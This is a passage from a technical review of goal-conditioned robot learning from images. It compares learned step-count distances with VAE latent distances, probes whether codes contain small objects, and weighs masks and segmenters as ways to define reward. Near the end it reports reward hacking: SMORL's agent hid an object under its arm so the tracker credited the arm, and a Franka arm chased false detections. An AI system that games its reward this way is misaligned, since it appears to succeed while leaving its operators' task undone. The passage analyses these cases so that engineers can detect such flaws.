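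Two random images almost never match, so most training goals come from later in the same recording. If all goals came from there, the network would train only on goals the robot had reached and would underestimate the distance to goals it had not. Tian and colleagues therefore add "negative" goals from other recordings. They warn that a learned distance is likely to rely too much on the arm, because the arm's position predicts the number of steps to the goal so well. They therefore choose negative goals in which the arm has nearly the same joint angles as in the current image. The objects are then usually the main difference, so the network has to use them. This method requires the robot's joint angles during training but no labels for the objects.

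At test time, a second network predicts the images that would follow from many candidate action sequences. The planner chooses the sequence whose last predicted image has the shortest estimated distance to the goal.

### Comparison with RIG

Tian and colleagues tested this system on a simulated arm that pushes objects and another that slides a door, with 100 goals per task and five random seeds. The system trained on 10,000 recordings of 30 random steps each. Of the methods compared, only RIG could collect further experience. Many methods did well at reaching a position, but the step-count system did better than RIG and the other baselines on the harder pushing and door tasks. Its lead was largest when the goal image showed the arm away from the object, so that the robot had to move the object and then withdraw. It succeeded in 55% of episodes with one object on the table and 45% with three.

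RIG trains a policy, so this comparison tests planning as well as the distance. Planning made a large difference, since choosing actions directly from Q, without the image predictor, succeeded in only 19% and 16% of the pushing episodes. To test the distance alone, Tian and colleagues kept the planner and the image predictor the same and replaced the learned distance with the latent distance of a VAE, as in RIG. The learned distance led to higher success on every pushing task. Negative goals with a matching arm pose also improved success, especially when the arm had to withdraw.

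On a real robot, the system opened a drawer in 8 of 10 attempts and closed it in 7 of 10. A planner that used pixel error opened it in 5 and never closed it. Closing is the better test because the arm can match its pose in the goal image without closing the drawer. However, the negative goals made the system less precise at placing the arm.

### Whether a step count can recover a missing object

Tian and colleagues' network takes images as input rather than codes from a frozen encoder, so it can learn to detect an object that a VAE would omit. A distance computed from frozen codes cannot recover an omitted object, because two images with the same code always get the same distance to the goal. If the puck changes the code only slightly, a learned distance can give that change more weight. For example, a difference of 0.1 in the puck's entry could add 30 steps to the estimate, while a difference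 of 2 in the arm's entry adds 5.

This limit also applies to methods that add a learned distance to a finished model. For example, Trajectory Reachability Metrics (Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains an extra network to rank predicted outcomes. The network can correct a poor distance, but only with information the code already contains.

Tian and colleagues' network measures distance to the goal from images, but during planning another network predicts those images, and it is trained on squared pixel error. A small puck can therefore blur or disappear before the planner measures how far it is from the goal.

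## Is the object missing from the code or only faint in the distance?

Reweighting the entries of a code, decoding positions from it and learning a step count all start from the finished code, so they can help only if the code changes when the object moves. If it doesn't, an engineer has to retrain the encoder with masks, a weighted loss, separate object codes or no decoder. Part of the disagreement between the proposals is therefore about whether the code changes, which an engineer can measure.

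### What a new distance can recover

Take two images, s and s′, that differ only in where the puck lies. If the encoder gives both the same code, then

f(e(s), g) = f(e(s′), g)

for every goal code g and every function f, from a weighted sum to a large neural network. No reward computed from this code can distinguish a delivered puck from an undelivered one.

A faint puck is easier to deal with. In the earlier example, the arm's entry differed from the goal by 2 and the puck's by 0.1. Multiplying the puck's entry by 20 makes the two contribute equally to the distance without changing the encoder.

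Hu and colleagues prove that a code can contain an object's position exactly while distances in the code are almost unrelated to it. In their construction, k entries have a variance of 1 and nothing to do with the state, and m entries copy the state at a smaller scale α. A linear probe recovers the state perfectly, but the correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance is only

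1/√(1 + k/(mα⁴)).

With as many arm entries as puck entries and α = 0.05, the ratio of 0.1 to 2, the correlation is 0.0025.

Rescaling has a limit because it also multiplies errors. If camera noise or an inaccurate prediction shifts the puck's entry by 0.05, a weight of 20 turns the shift into 1, which is half the puck's own contribution. A puck that changes the code by less than these errors do is effectively missing from it.

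### A test with two measurements

To tell the two cases apart, an engineer needs images with known object positions, in which the arm and the object move independently. The engineer first measures how well a probe predicts the object's position from the frozen code. A few thousand images can be enough. *GOLeWM* (2026) trained probes for the block-pushing task Push-T on 2,800 frames and tested them on 1,200. The engineer then measures how strongly latent distance correlates, over pairs of images, with the distance between the object's true positions.

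The arm has to vary within these pairs. If it stays still, even a very faintly encoded puck can produce a perfect correlation, because nothing else contributes to the distance. Pairs with a still arm provide a separate check. If the latent distance stays at zero while the puck moves, the code omits the puck.

| Probe for object position | Latent distance follows the object | Likely diagnosis | What to change |
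|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Code and distance both work | Policy, planner or predictions |
| Good | No | Object is faint | Distance |
| Poor | No | Object is missing | Encoder's training |
| Poor | Yes | Measurements conflict | The test itself |

The result in the last row should not occur in a sound test, because distances to several known goals would determine the object's position, just as distances to landmarks determine a place on a map. If the distance changes with the object's position and the probe still fails, the probe may be too simple, or the arm may have moved with the object in the image pairs.

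A probe can also overstate how much information a code contains about an object. If the positions of the arm and the puck have a correlation of 0.5, a linear probe can explain 25% of the variance in the puck's position from a code that contains only the arm's position. An untrained encoder is another useful baseline, since random filters preserve some information about any image.

If the probe is linear, two poor results don't prove that the object is missing from the code. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) reports that ordinary VAEs often encode an object's position discontinuously, so that neighbouring positions get unrelated codes. Images of an object in two neighbouring positions normally get similar codes because the two copies of the object overlap. Smaller objects overlap less, so training does less to keep those codes close. The code may then contain the puck's position in a scrambled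 form that neither a linear probe nor the Euclidean distance picks up. A nonlinear probe could still find the position, and a learned distance could use it. In the paper's images of circles, giving the decoder explicit pixel coordinates largely prevented the scrambling.

Much of the earlier evidence includes only one of the two measurements. Wang and colleagues plotted distances for ROLL but did not probe for position, and the work on perceptual losses reported position probes but no distances.

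### Positions that a probe can read but the distance ignores

Two studies provide both measurements for TwoRoom, a simple navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal that may be on the other side of a wall with a doorway. The planner uses LeWorldModel, the decoder-free world model described earlier.

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe of the code explained 99.8% of the variance in the agent's position. The directions the probe used accounted for only 0.5–0.7% of the squared latent distance. In an evaluation with distant goals, planning by the full latent distance succeeded in 1.7% of cases, and a much larger search raised this only to 2.5%. Planning by the probe's directions alone succeeded in 90.8% of cases, while planning by the rest of the code succeeded in 1.7%. The encoder and predictor were the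 same throughout, so the failures came from the distance measure.

The hard part is finding the right directions without position labels. Simple rescaling and linear adjustments did not produce reliable navigation in Li and colleagues' tests, and weighting entries by their precision had already made RIG's reward worse in the comparison by Nair and colleagues. A small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames of one recording reached 96.7% success on the main evaluation, against 7.0% for latent distance. When trained on shuffled step counts, it never succeeded.

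In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that average latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, levelled off, and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a far goal could improve the score. When Singh replaced latent distance with the distance between positions decoded by a linear probe, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 88%. A learned step count raised it to 98%. The step count was also 24% higher between two places on opposite sides of the wall than between two equally distant places in the same room. A distance learned this way can account for barriers, which ROLL's reward does not.

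The learned distance was less robust than the decoded position, however. With the weights released by Maes and colleagues, using the decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while using the learned distance raised it only to 34%. Singh attributes the weaker result to that model's less accurate predictions. The planner applies the distance to predicted codes, and a distance network trained only on codes of real frames made errors 74% larger on predicted codes. Training the network on both kinds of codes nearly removed this difference, but planning with it was still less successful than planning with the linear probe.

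Singh tested one seed per model, with 50 episodes per comparison. In TwoRoom only the agent moves, so there is no arm whose movement could outweigh an object's in the distance, and LeWorldModel learns without reconstruction. The results show that a position can be almost perfectly readable from the code and still have no useful influence on a plan, but they don't show how often this happens to a puck in a VAE.

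One encoder can also fail in both ways. In Hu and colleagues' cube task, a linear probe could read the cube's position from LeWorldModel's code almost perfectly. For one of the two numbers describing the gripper's rotation, the probe did worse than always guessing the average, and a small nonlinear network did no better. A new distance could therefore give the cube more weight, but it would have little information about that part of the gripper's rotation. When Hu and colleagues added state information during the encoder's training, the linear probe explained about 99% of that number's variance.

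### Small objects that a probe cannot find

Evidence that small objects are missing from the code comes mainly from video games. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained encoders to represent frames from 22 games as codes of 256 numbers, then used linear probes to predict where things were on the screen. The small objects were mostly balls and missiles. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

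| Encoder | Small objects | Player's character | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ST-DIM (contrastive, no decoder) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Trained with the true labels | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

For small objects, the VAE's code was no better than an untrained network's. Anand and colleagues explain that getting a small object wrong adds little to the error of a model that tries to reproduce every pixel. But the VAE also failed to improve on the untrained network for the player's character and did worse on other objects, so size cannot be the whole explanation. A model trained to predict the next frame also minimises pixel error, yet it scored much higher. The probes were linear, so they may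 have missed some positions that the code held in a nonlinear form.

Encoders trained without a decoder can leave out other information. In the game Boxing, a contrastive encoder scored 0.79 for the on-screen clock but 0.19 for the player's horizontal position. An encoder trained to predict the next frame scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 for the position. Although the clock takes up few pixels, the contrastive encoder could achieve most of the reduction in its loss from the clock alone.

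*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a more practical check, in which a trained agent plays from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. In Pong, the agent scored much lower with a VAE's reconstructions than with those from a model whose loss gave more weight to the pixels that influenced the agent. The paper explains that the ball is so small that the VAE mostly ignores it.

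### Signal and distractors in a linear system

In these experiments the encoder, the loss and the length of the code all affect the result. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, separated them in a system simple enough to analyse. It has a hidden signal s of four numbers, which oscillate smoothly with some added noise. Four distractors d evolve independently of the signal, each keeping 90% of its value from one step to the next and adding fresh noise. The encoder receives 20 numbers,

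x = Cs + σDd + e,

where C and D are fixed mixing matrices, e is observation noise and σ sets the strength of the distractors. It compresses these into a code of four, and a linear probe then tries to recover the signal.

As σ increased, the VAE's probe score fell to about zero, while the joint-embedding model's score stayed high. Potapov and colleagues suspected the comparison was unfair, because the joint-embedding model learned to predict the next time step and the VAE only reconstructed the current one. They added a predictor to the VAE and trained it to reconstruct the next observation as well. The score no longer collapsed, but it stayed at around 10–20%.

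An encoder with random weights did better than both VAEs, so training for reconstruction had made the code worse than no training. Potapov and colleagues then dropped the reconstruction loss and trained the encoder and the predictor in turn, each with the other frozen. The scores came close to those of joint-embedding training.

With weak distractors, the signal was in principal components 1–4. As the distractors grew stronger, it moved to components 5–8, from which a probe recovered it better than from the joint-embedding code. The first four components then scored about as badly as the VAE. The signal was no harder to extract than before, but it no longer ranked in the top four components by variance, so a code of four numbers had no room for it. This agrees with Wang and Ziyin's result that a short linear VAE keeps the factors with the largest variance.

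Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder whose code has more than four entries. All of them contribute to the reconstruction, but a trainable gate selects only four for predicting the next time step. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction and prediction errors. To keep the encoder from reducing the prediction error by shrinking the code, they fixed the length of each entry's weight vector. This gated autoencoder matched or beat joint-embedding training while still reconstructing its input. It had trouble only without distractors, because components that never vary are easy to predict.

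In this system, the code lacked the capacity to hold the signal, and lengthening it solved that problem. But a longer code alone would have left the signal faint. If the signal and the distractors vary equally at σ = 1, the signal accounts for about 1/37 (less than 3%) of the squared distance between eight-component codes at σ = 6. The gate identifies the useful half of the code.

It is unclear whether the gate would work for a puck. Potapov and colleagues define the signal in advance and suggest predictability as a practical way to recognise it. As with joint embedding, a gate that selects predictable components could keep the arm and discard the puck's motion after a collision. The system also has no images, so it doesn't capture how a moving object's variance splits among many patterns. Potapov and colleagues measured no distances to goals, found large variations between runs, and leave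 open whether the method extends to nonlinear models.

### Longer codes and looser penalties

Capacity can mean the number of entries in the code or the amount of information they can carry under the penalty. Potapov and colleagues' VAE ran out of entries. But in the linear VAE described earlier, the penalty keeps any factor with a pixel variance below βs² out of the code, even when entries are free. *An Exploration of Learnt Representations of W Jets* (2021), a study of particle-collision data, derives the same threshold. For the example puck with ten possible positions, each pattern has a variance of 0.02. This is below the threshold when βs² = 0.05, so lengthening the code would only add inactive dimensions.

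*Enabling Visual Action Planning for Object Manipulation through Latent Space Roadmap* (2021) reports results across a range of code lengths for VAEs used in planning simulated manipulation tasks.

| Entries in the code | Normal box stacking | Hard box stacking | Rope and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 62.7% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 56.2% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 99.96% | 62.7% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
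| 16 | 100% | 95.9% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.6% |

As the code got longer, performance rose steeply until the code could hold what the task required, then levelled off. Twelve entries were enough for all three tasks. The sweep did not vary the size of the objects, so it can't show whether smaller ones need longer codes.

The most relevant evidence for looser penalties is still the simulation by Laversanne-Finot and colleagues, in which the smaller of two balls usually entered the code later than the larger one, after the information limit had risen further. That experiment did not vary object size and code length together.

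### Balls that vanish from generated pictures

World models for video games provide more recent examples, and a missing ball is easy to see in the frames they generate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze five such models after training and let an outside policy play inside them. All five made obvious mistakes. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, which learns by reconstruction, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND, which generates frames with a diffusion model.

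Lu and colleagues then added a loss term for the average error over the ball's pixels. They retrained each model with and without it, and trained new policies entirely on the generated frames. In real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3 and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND. Two other models improved by about 12 points, and the fifth stayed at −21. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because they used the same scores to choose the strength of the extra loss.

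A ball's disappearance from a generated sequence does not prove that the code omits it, because the predictor can lose track of a ball that the encoder represents in real frames. The two models whose generated sequences improved least illustrate this. Simulus first learns to encode images and then separately learns to predict codes. The ball loss applied only to the first stage, and the generated sequences did not clearly improve. In STORM, the main problem was that the game responded wrongly to actions.

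Larger codes often recover small objects. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that a VAE with 32 latent channels faithfully reproduced the eggs in the game Alien, which are small dots. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, studied Crafter, a survival game in which DreamerV3's reconstructions lost diamonds and arrows. They replaced DreamerV3's single group of code variables with a 4-by-4 grid of groups and added a new method for predicting them. The pixel error fell by more than half, and the game score rose from 34.9% to 40.4%. In their own transformer-based model, the same change raised the score from 31.8% to 58.1%.

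A larger network with DreamerV3's ordinary code reached 39.6% but never collected a diamond. The lack of diamonds is weaker evidence of poor vision than it seems, because collecting them requires an iron pickaxe, which this agent never made. Even the model with the grid, which made the pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes, collected diamonds in only 0.5%.

Whether the code keeps a small object also depends on what else changes in the picture. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest version of a world model often left out the ball in Breakout, while a larger version usually drew it. The smallest version did not have this problem in Pong, which has a similar ball but no coloured bricks. This fits the account in which objects compete for limited space in the code.

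Changing the training objective can help without enlarging the code. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) kept DreamerV3's latent state but replaced the reconstruction loss with one that matches the latent state to the encoder's own features. On control tasks with shrunken objects, including a target a third of its usual size, the resulting agent did substantially better than DreamerV3. Both agents also learned to predict rewards, which put additional pressure on their encoders to represent the target.

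Diffusion models have a mixed record with small details. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), the paper that introduced DIAMOND, argues that compact discrete codes can lose visual details that matter for play, and reports higher scores with a diffusion model. DIAMOND avoids that loss by predicting pixels directly, so it has no compact code in which to measure distance to a goal. General-purpose diffusion models are less reliable with small objects. *From Observations to Events* (2026) tested several pretrained video generators on Breakout and Pong and found that they often missed how small objects moved. In one Breakout sequence, the ball was missing. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a ball that vanished from the reconstructions of Cosmos, a large pretrained video model, while it was still visible in the original frames. The paper suggests the ball's small size as a cause but calls this speculative.

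A ball in the reconstructed image proves little either, because a decoder that has learned what Pong looks like can draw one in a plausible place. To find out whether the code contains the ball's position, researchers must compare the true position with a probe's estimate or with the position measured in the reconstruction.

### How a larger code can make the object fainter

Even when extra capacity lets the code represent the puck, the puck's share of the distance can fall, because a larger code can also represent many other things.

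Suppose a scene contains the 1,000-pixel arm in four possible places (three patterns with a variance of 2.5 each), the change in lighting (0.92), the puck (0.2), and 20 minor patterns such as shadows and reflections (0.02 each). A linear VAE with 25 entries gives these results:

| βs² | Active entries | Information about the puck (nats) | Puck's share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.69 | 16% |
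| 0.005 | 25 | 1.84 | 5% |

With the looser penalty, the code carries more than twice as much information about the puck, and reconstructions of the puck improve. But the 20 minor patterns now contribute 15 times as much to the squared distance as the puck does. An engineer who judged the encoder by its reconstructions would prefer the looser penalty, although it gives the robot a worse reward.

Singh's comparison of trained models is consistent with this. In one model, the codes varied along about 19 effective dimensions out of 192, and planning by latent distance reached 66% of distant goals. In another, the codes varied along about 68 effective dimensions, and the same planning method reached 26%, even though a probe could read the agent's position from the codes almost perfectly. The two models also differed in how they received past frames and actions, so the number of dimensions may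 not be the cause of the gap in success rates.

For a robot with a puck, extra capacity helps most when combined with a new distance. A larger code is more likely to contain the puck's position, and a distance based on a probe or a learned step count can then leave out the shadows and reflections. None of the studies discussed here has tried this combination on a VAE trained on images of a small object beside a moving arm, or made both measurements on such a VAE.

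## Who decides which objects count, and what a wrong choice costs

Someone must choose an object before probing a code for its position or checking whether latent distance follows it. The goal picture alone doesn't determine which object to choose. A picture with the arm in one corner and the puck in another fits at least three requests: move the puck to its pictured position, move the arm to its pictured position, or do both.

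Zadaianchuk and colleagues express the missing information as a function m, which extracts from the full state s the part that the goal concerns. The reward is then

r = −‖m(s) − g‖.

The function m returns the puck's coordinates if the user wants the puck moved, or the arm's coordinates if the user wants the arm parked. Someone has to supply m, because a photograph shows only the state and doesn't indicate which coordinates matter.

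The choice of m can reverse which of two outcomes earns the higher reward. When the arm dominates the latent distance, a robot that aligns its arm and ignores the puck scores better than one that delivers the puck but leaves its arm elsewhere. A user who cared only about the puck would prefer the second robot.

More pictures of the goal could make it clearer which objects count. Two photographs with the puck in the same place and the arm in different poses would show that the arm's pose doesn't matter. Most systems take a single picture, though, and rely on another source to determine which objects count.

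### Sources of the judgement

Some of the errors in this table come from published experiments, and others follow from how each method works.

| What decides | What a person must supply | What it can wrongly leave out | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel variance (whole-image distance) | Nothing beyond the images | Small, faint or rarely moved objects | The arm, changes in lighting |
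| Removal of the robot and static background | A fixed camera and footage without objects | A gripper pose that is itself the goal, a handle fixed to the background | Anything new in view, such as a forgotten cup |
| A segmenter tuned on a few images | One to ten labelled images | Whatever the labeller overlooked, small objects | Objects that resemble the labelled ones |
| A detector prompted with words | The object's name | The difference between a cup and its handle | False detections |
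| A controller's sensitivity | A task reward to train the controller | Objects the controller has not learned to use | A background it has never seen change |
| Change between frames | A threshold and a time interval | Objects that matter but stay still | The arm, flicker, a moving background |
| Predictability | Recordings, sometimes with actions | A puck's motion after a collision | A constant background, a clock, the arm |

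ROLL removes the robot and the background because Wang and colleagues assume that goals usually refer to movable objects. That is often true, but a user might photograph the gripper parked beside a puck that is already in place. The masked images would then match from the start, so the robot would earn the highest possible reward for doing nothing. Removing the background causes a different problem. If a drawer was closed and in view while the camera recorded the background, ROLL treats the closed drawer as background, so a goal picture of it gives an empty mask and the goal code contains nothing about the drawer.

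Labelling the relevant regions by hand avoids such fixed rules, but the labeller can misjudge the task. Kim and colleagues describe such a mistake with Segmentation Dreamer, whose decoder rebuilds only the marked regions. They marked the body of a simulated cheetah learning to run, but not the ground. Even with exact masks, the agent did worse than an ordinary Dreamer agent trained without distracting backgrounds. The cheetah runs by pushing off the ground, and adding the ground to the mask made learning faster and brought the score closer to the ordinary agent's. They also point out that some tasks have no complete list of relevant objects. A self-driving car, for example, has to notice obstacles that nobody thought to label.

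A word prompt is the easiest of these choices to change, since the user can type a different name for the next task. But it still selects whole objects, and Shahriar and colleagues note that the box around a cup does not distinguish the handle, which a robot may need to grasp. Their policy also receives the colour image, so it could learn to find the handle if doing so increased its reward.

### Leaving the choice to training

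The methods in the last three rows of the table don't need anyone to name an object. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) weights Dreamer's reconstruction loss by how strongly each pixel affects the policy's action, averaged over each region that a pretrained segmentation network outlines.

Like other weights taken from a controller, these emphasise the puck only if the policy already uses it, and early in training the policy's sensitivities are small and almost random. Hutson and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. To guard against it, they give every pixel a weight of at least 0.1, where the average is 1. This may be too little for a small object. In the linear model at βs² = 0.05, the code includes the example puck, whose variance is 0.2. A weight of 0.1 reduces that variance to 0.02, and the code then omits the puck.

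A controller can also be sensitive to the wrong things. On the cheetah task with its normal, static background, weighting each pixel by its raw sensitivity lowered the average score from 521 to 418. Hutson and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only with a static background may react strongly to any change in it. Averaging the sensitivities over regions raised the score to 654. These differences are uncertain because each version was run with only three seeds.

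Detecting change between frames takes less computation. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second encoder to DreamerV3 that receives only the pixels that have just changed and their surroundings. Across 26 Atari games, the mean score relative to human players rose from 125% to 157%. But in Gopher the player has to protect carrots that never move, so *DyMoDreamer* also keeps the code of the whole frame. With a goal image, a mask based on change alone would fail when a puck reaches its target, because the puck stops moving and disappears from the mask.

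The same weakness affects evaluation. When scoring predicted videos, *ACWM-Phys* (2026) weights each pixel's error by 0.01 plus the largest change at that pixel in the true video. If a model wrongly predicts that a resting puck slides away, the error falls mostly on pixels with a weight near 0.01 and barely affects the score.

Joint-embedding training uses predictability as its criterion, but *H-JEPA* includes a proof that an encoder can reduce its prediction error to zero by encoding only the background, meaning whatever stays constant within an episode but differs between episodes. The usual requirement that codes vary across the training images does not prevent this, because the backgrounds vary too. Predictability also does not distinguish the background from a clock that moves predictably or an arm that follows its commands exactly.

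*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) shows this effect in experiments with three moving or stationary dots. The joint-embedding code gave the position of a stationary dot with an error of 0.066. For a dot that the agent controlled, the error was 0.277, no better than the 0.235 expected by chance. One remedy is inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from two consecutive codes. This reduced the error for the controlled dot to 0.035 but raised it to 0.272 for the stationary one. An encoder trained this way may also overlook a puck at rest, because the arm's movement alone reveals the action. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) finds that two contrastive architectures fail in similar ways and attributes this to their shared training objective.

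Hutson and colleagues tested how a predictable but useless background affects performance. They placed coloured grids behind the cheetah. The grids depended only on the elapsed time and the agent's last action. DreamerV3 reproduced them very well, but the cheetah became blurred or vanished from its reconstructions. DreamerV3's score fell from 521 to 158, and that of DreamerPro, which does not reconstruct images, fell from 908 to 40. With weights from the policy, the score was 383, compared with 712 on the normal background, so the weighting helped considerably but did not remove the distraction.

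### When the mask is wrong

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, using masks only in the training loss, and not in the encoder's input, helped more as the quality of the masks in the test episodes fell. The policy itself can cause bad masks. Weaker agents often left a cart and its pole at the edge of the track, where the segmentation network had trouble finding the pole.

Small objects are again the hard case. Tuning on a single labelled image was enough for most of Kim and colleagues' control tasks, but failed on one where an arm reaches for a small target.

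Swapping the segmentation network is another way to vary mask quality. When Hutson and colleagues replaced theirs with a smaller one, the cheetah's scores hardly changed. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand while a black-and-white video plays behind it, the score fell from 418 to 187, and a larger version of the new network raised it to 465. The smaller network had trouble separating the platform from the video. Scores varied widely across the three seeds, but the recovery with the larger network suggests that the missing platform caused the drop.

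Wang and colleagues deliberately damaged masks in their occlusion test for ROLL, but they measured only the error in the puck's estimated position, not how a policy would respond. None of these experiments deliberately added a false object to a mask. Shahriar and colleagues list false detections, flicker and missing regions among the errors they have yet to study. False objects deserve priority, because when a mask determines the reward, the robot can be rewarded for acting on an object that isn't there.

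### How SMORL's agent earned reward without moving the object

SMORL, the system that pursues one object at a time, originally relied on the object tracker built into SCALOR. The tracker gives each object an identity number when it first detects it and keeps that number from frame to frame. At the start of each episode, SMORL chose one object and a target position for it. The reward depended on the distance between that position and whatever currently had the object's number.

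SCALOR assumes that two objects cannot be in the same position. This is true on a table, but in a camera image the arm can cover an object. Zadaianchuk and colleagues describe in an appendix how the agent learned to place its arm exactly above the object. Because the tracker relies on position, it assigned the object's number to the arm. The agent then moved its arm to the object's target and received the reward, while the object stayed where it was.

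This is why the final version of SMORL matches objects by appearance. In a plot of 3,000 appearance codes from a random policy, the arm and the three objects formed well-separated groups, so the arm should rarely be mistaken for an object. The fixed penalty for losing sight of the goal object, between 0.75 and 1.5 depending on the task, removes most of the agent's incentive to hide it. But with a penalty of 0.75, if the object were at a distance of 1 from its target, the agent would still earn more by hiding it than by leaving it visible.

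Shahriar and colleagues trained an agent to control a physical Franka arm using masks from Grounding DINO, and it exploited a similar flaw by pursuing false detections instead of the objects. Under the mask reward formula, a false box that covers 10% of the image earns 0.46 per step, while a real target that covers 2% earns 0.10.

### Why training finds flaws that a random test misses

In Shahriar and colleagues' study, Grounding DINO had worked well on the other physical arm, which ran a policy already trained in simulation. The detector only gave that policy its target, whereas on the Franka arm it also determined the reward from which the policy learned. The robots and scenes also differed, so the comparison is not exact.

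That difference matters even for rare errors. Suppose one camera image in 10,000 contains a false detection that earns the robot a high reward. An engineer who checks 1,000 random images has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Over the 100,000 training steps of the Franka runs, even a robot that moved at random would encounter about ten. Each occurrence raises the estimated value of the actions that led to it, so the robot returns to that situation and the error becomes more frequent.

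Training also steers a policy toward detection errors that overstate the reward and away from those that understate it, because the policy picks the actions with the highest estimated value. A random test can miss this problem, since it counts false detections and missed objects alike and the average error may look acceptable. For example, an arm moving at random would rarely stay precisely over a puck, but a policy can easily repeat that position once that raises the reward. To find such flaws, an engineer has to test the detector on images from the trained policy and compare the reward with the object's true position.

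### Visible errors and excluded goals

Supporters of masks can reply that a person watching a video of the masks would easily notice these failures, such as a box around an empty patch of table or an object's label on the robot's arm. A person can also inspect weights from a controller. In Hutson and colleagues' maps, sometimes only the cheetah's rear leg stands out. A whole-image distance provides nothing similar to inspect. Skew-Fit's policies aligned the arm and ignored the puck without exploiting any detection error, and their latent distance could still fall. But visible failures help only if someone checks for them, and the failed run on the Franka arm lasted more than five hours.

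Defenders of whole-image distance argue that it doesn't rule out any goal in advance. It can reward a parked gripper, a closed drawer or an object nobody thought to name. If the code contains everything in the scene, the distance reaches zero only when everything matches, so a perfect score means the robot has done what the user wanted, along with some things the user may not have cared about. If a mask selects the wrong objects, a robot can get a perfect score without starting the task.

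This defence holds only if the code is complete. An encoder that omits the puck can't represent any goal about it, and no one can detect the omission from the measured distance. If the code includes the puck, a user can decide what counts for each request, as Vélez García and colleagues propose for robots that observe coordinates. A wrong choice then leads to one failed attempt and a corrected request, whereas a mistake in the encoder's training affects every task until someone notices it and retrains the encoder.
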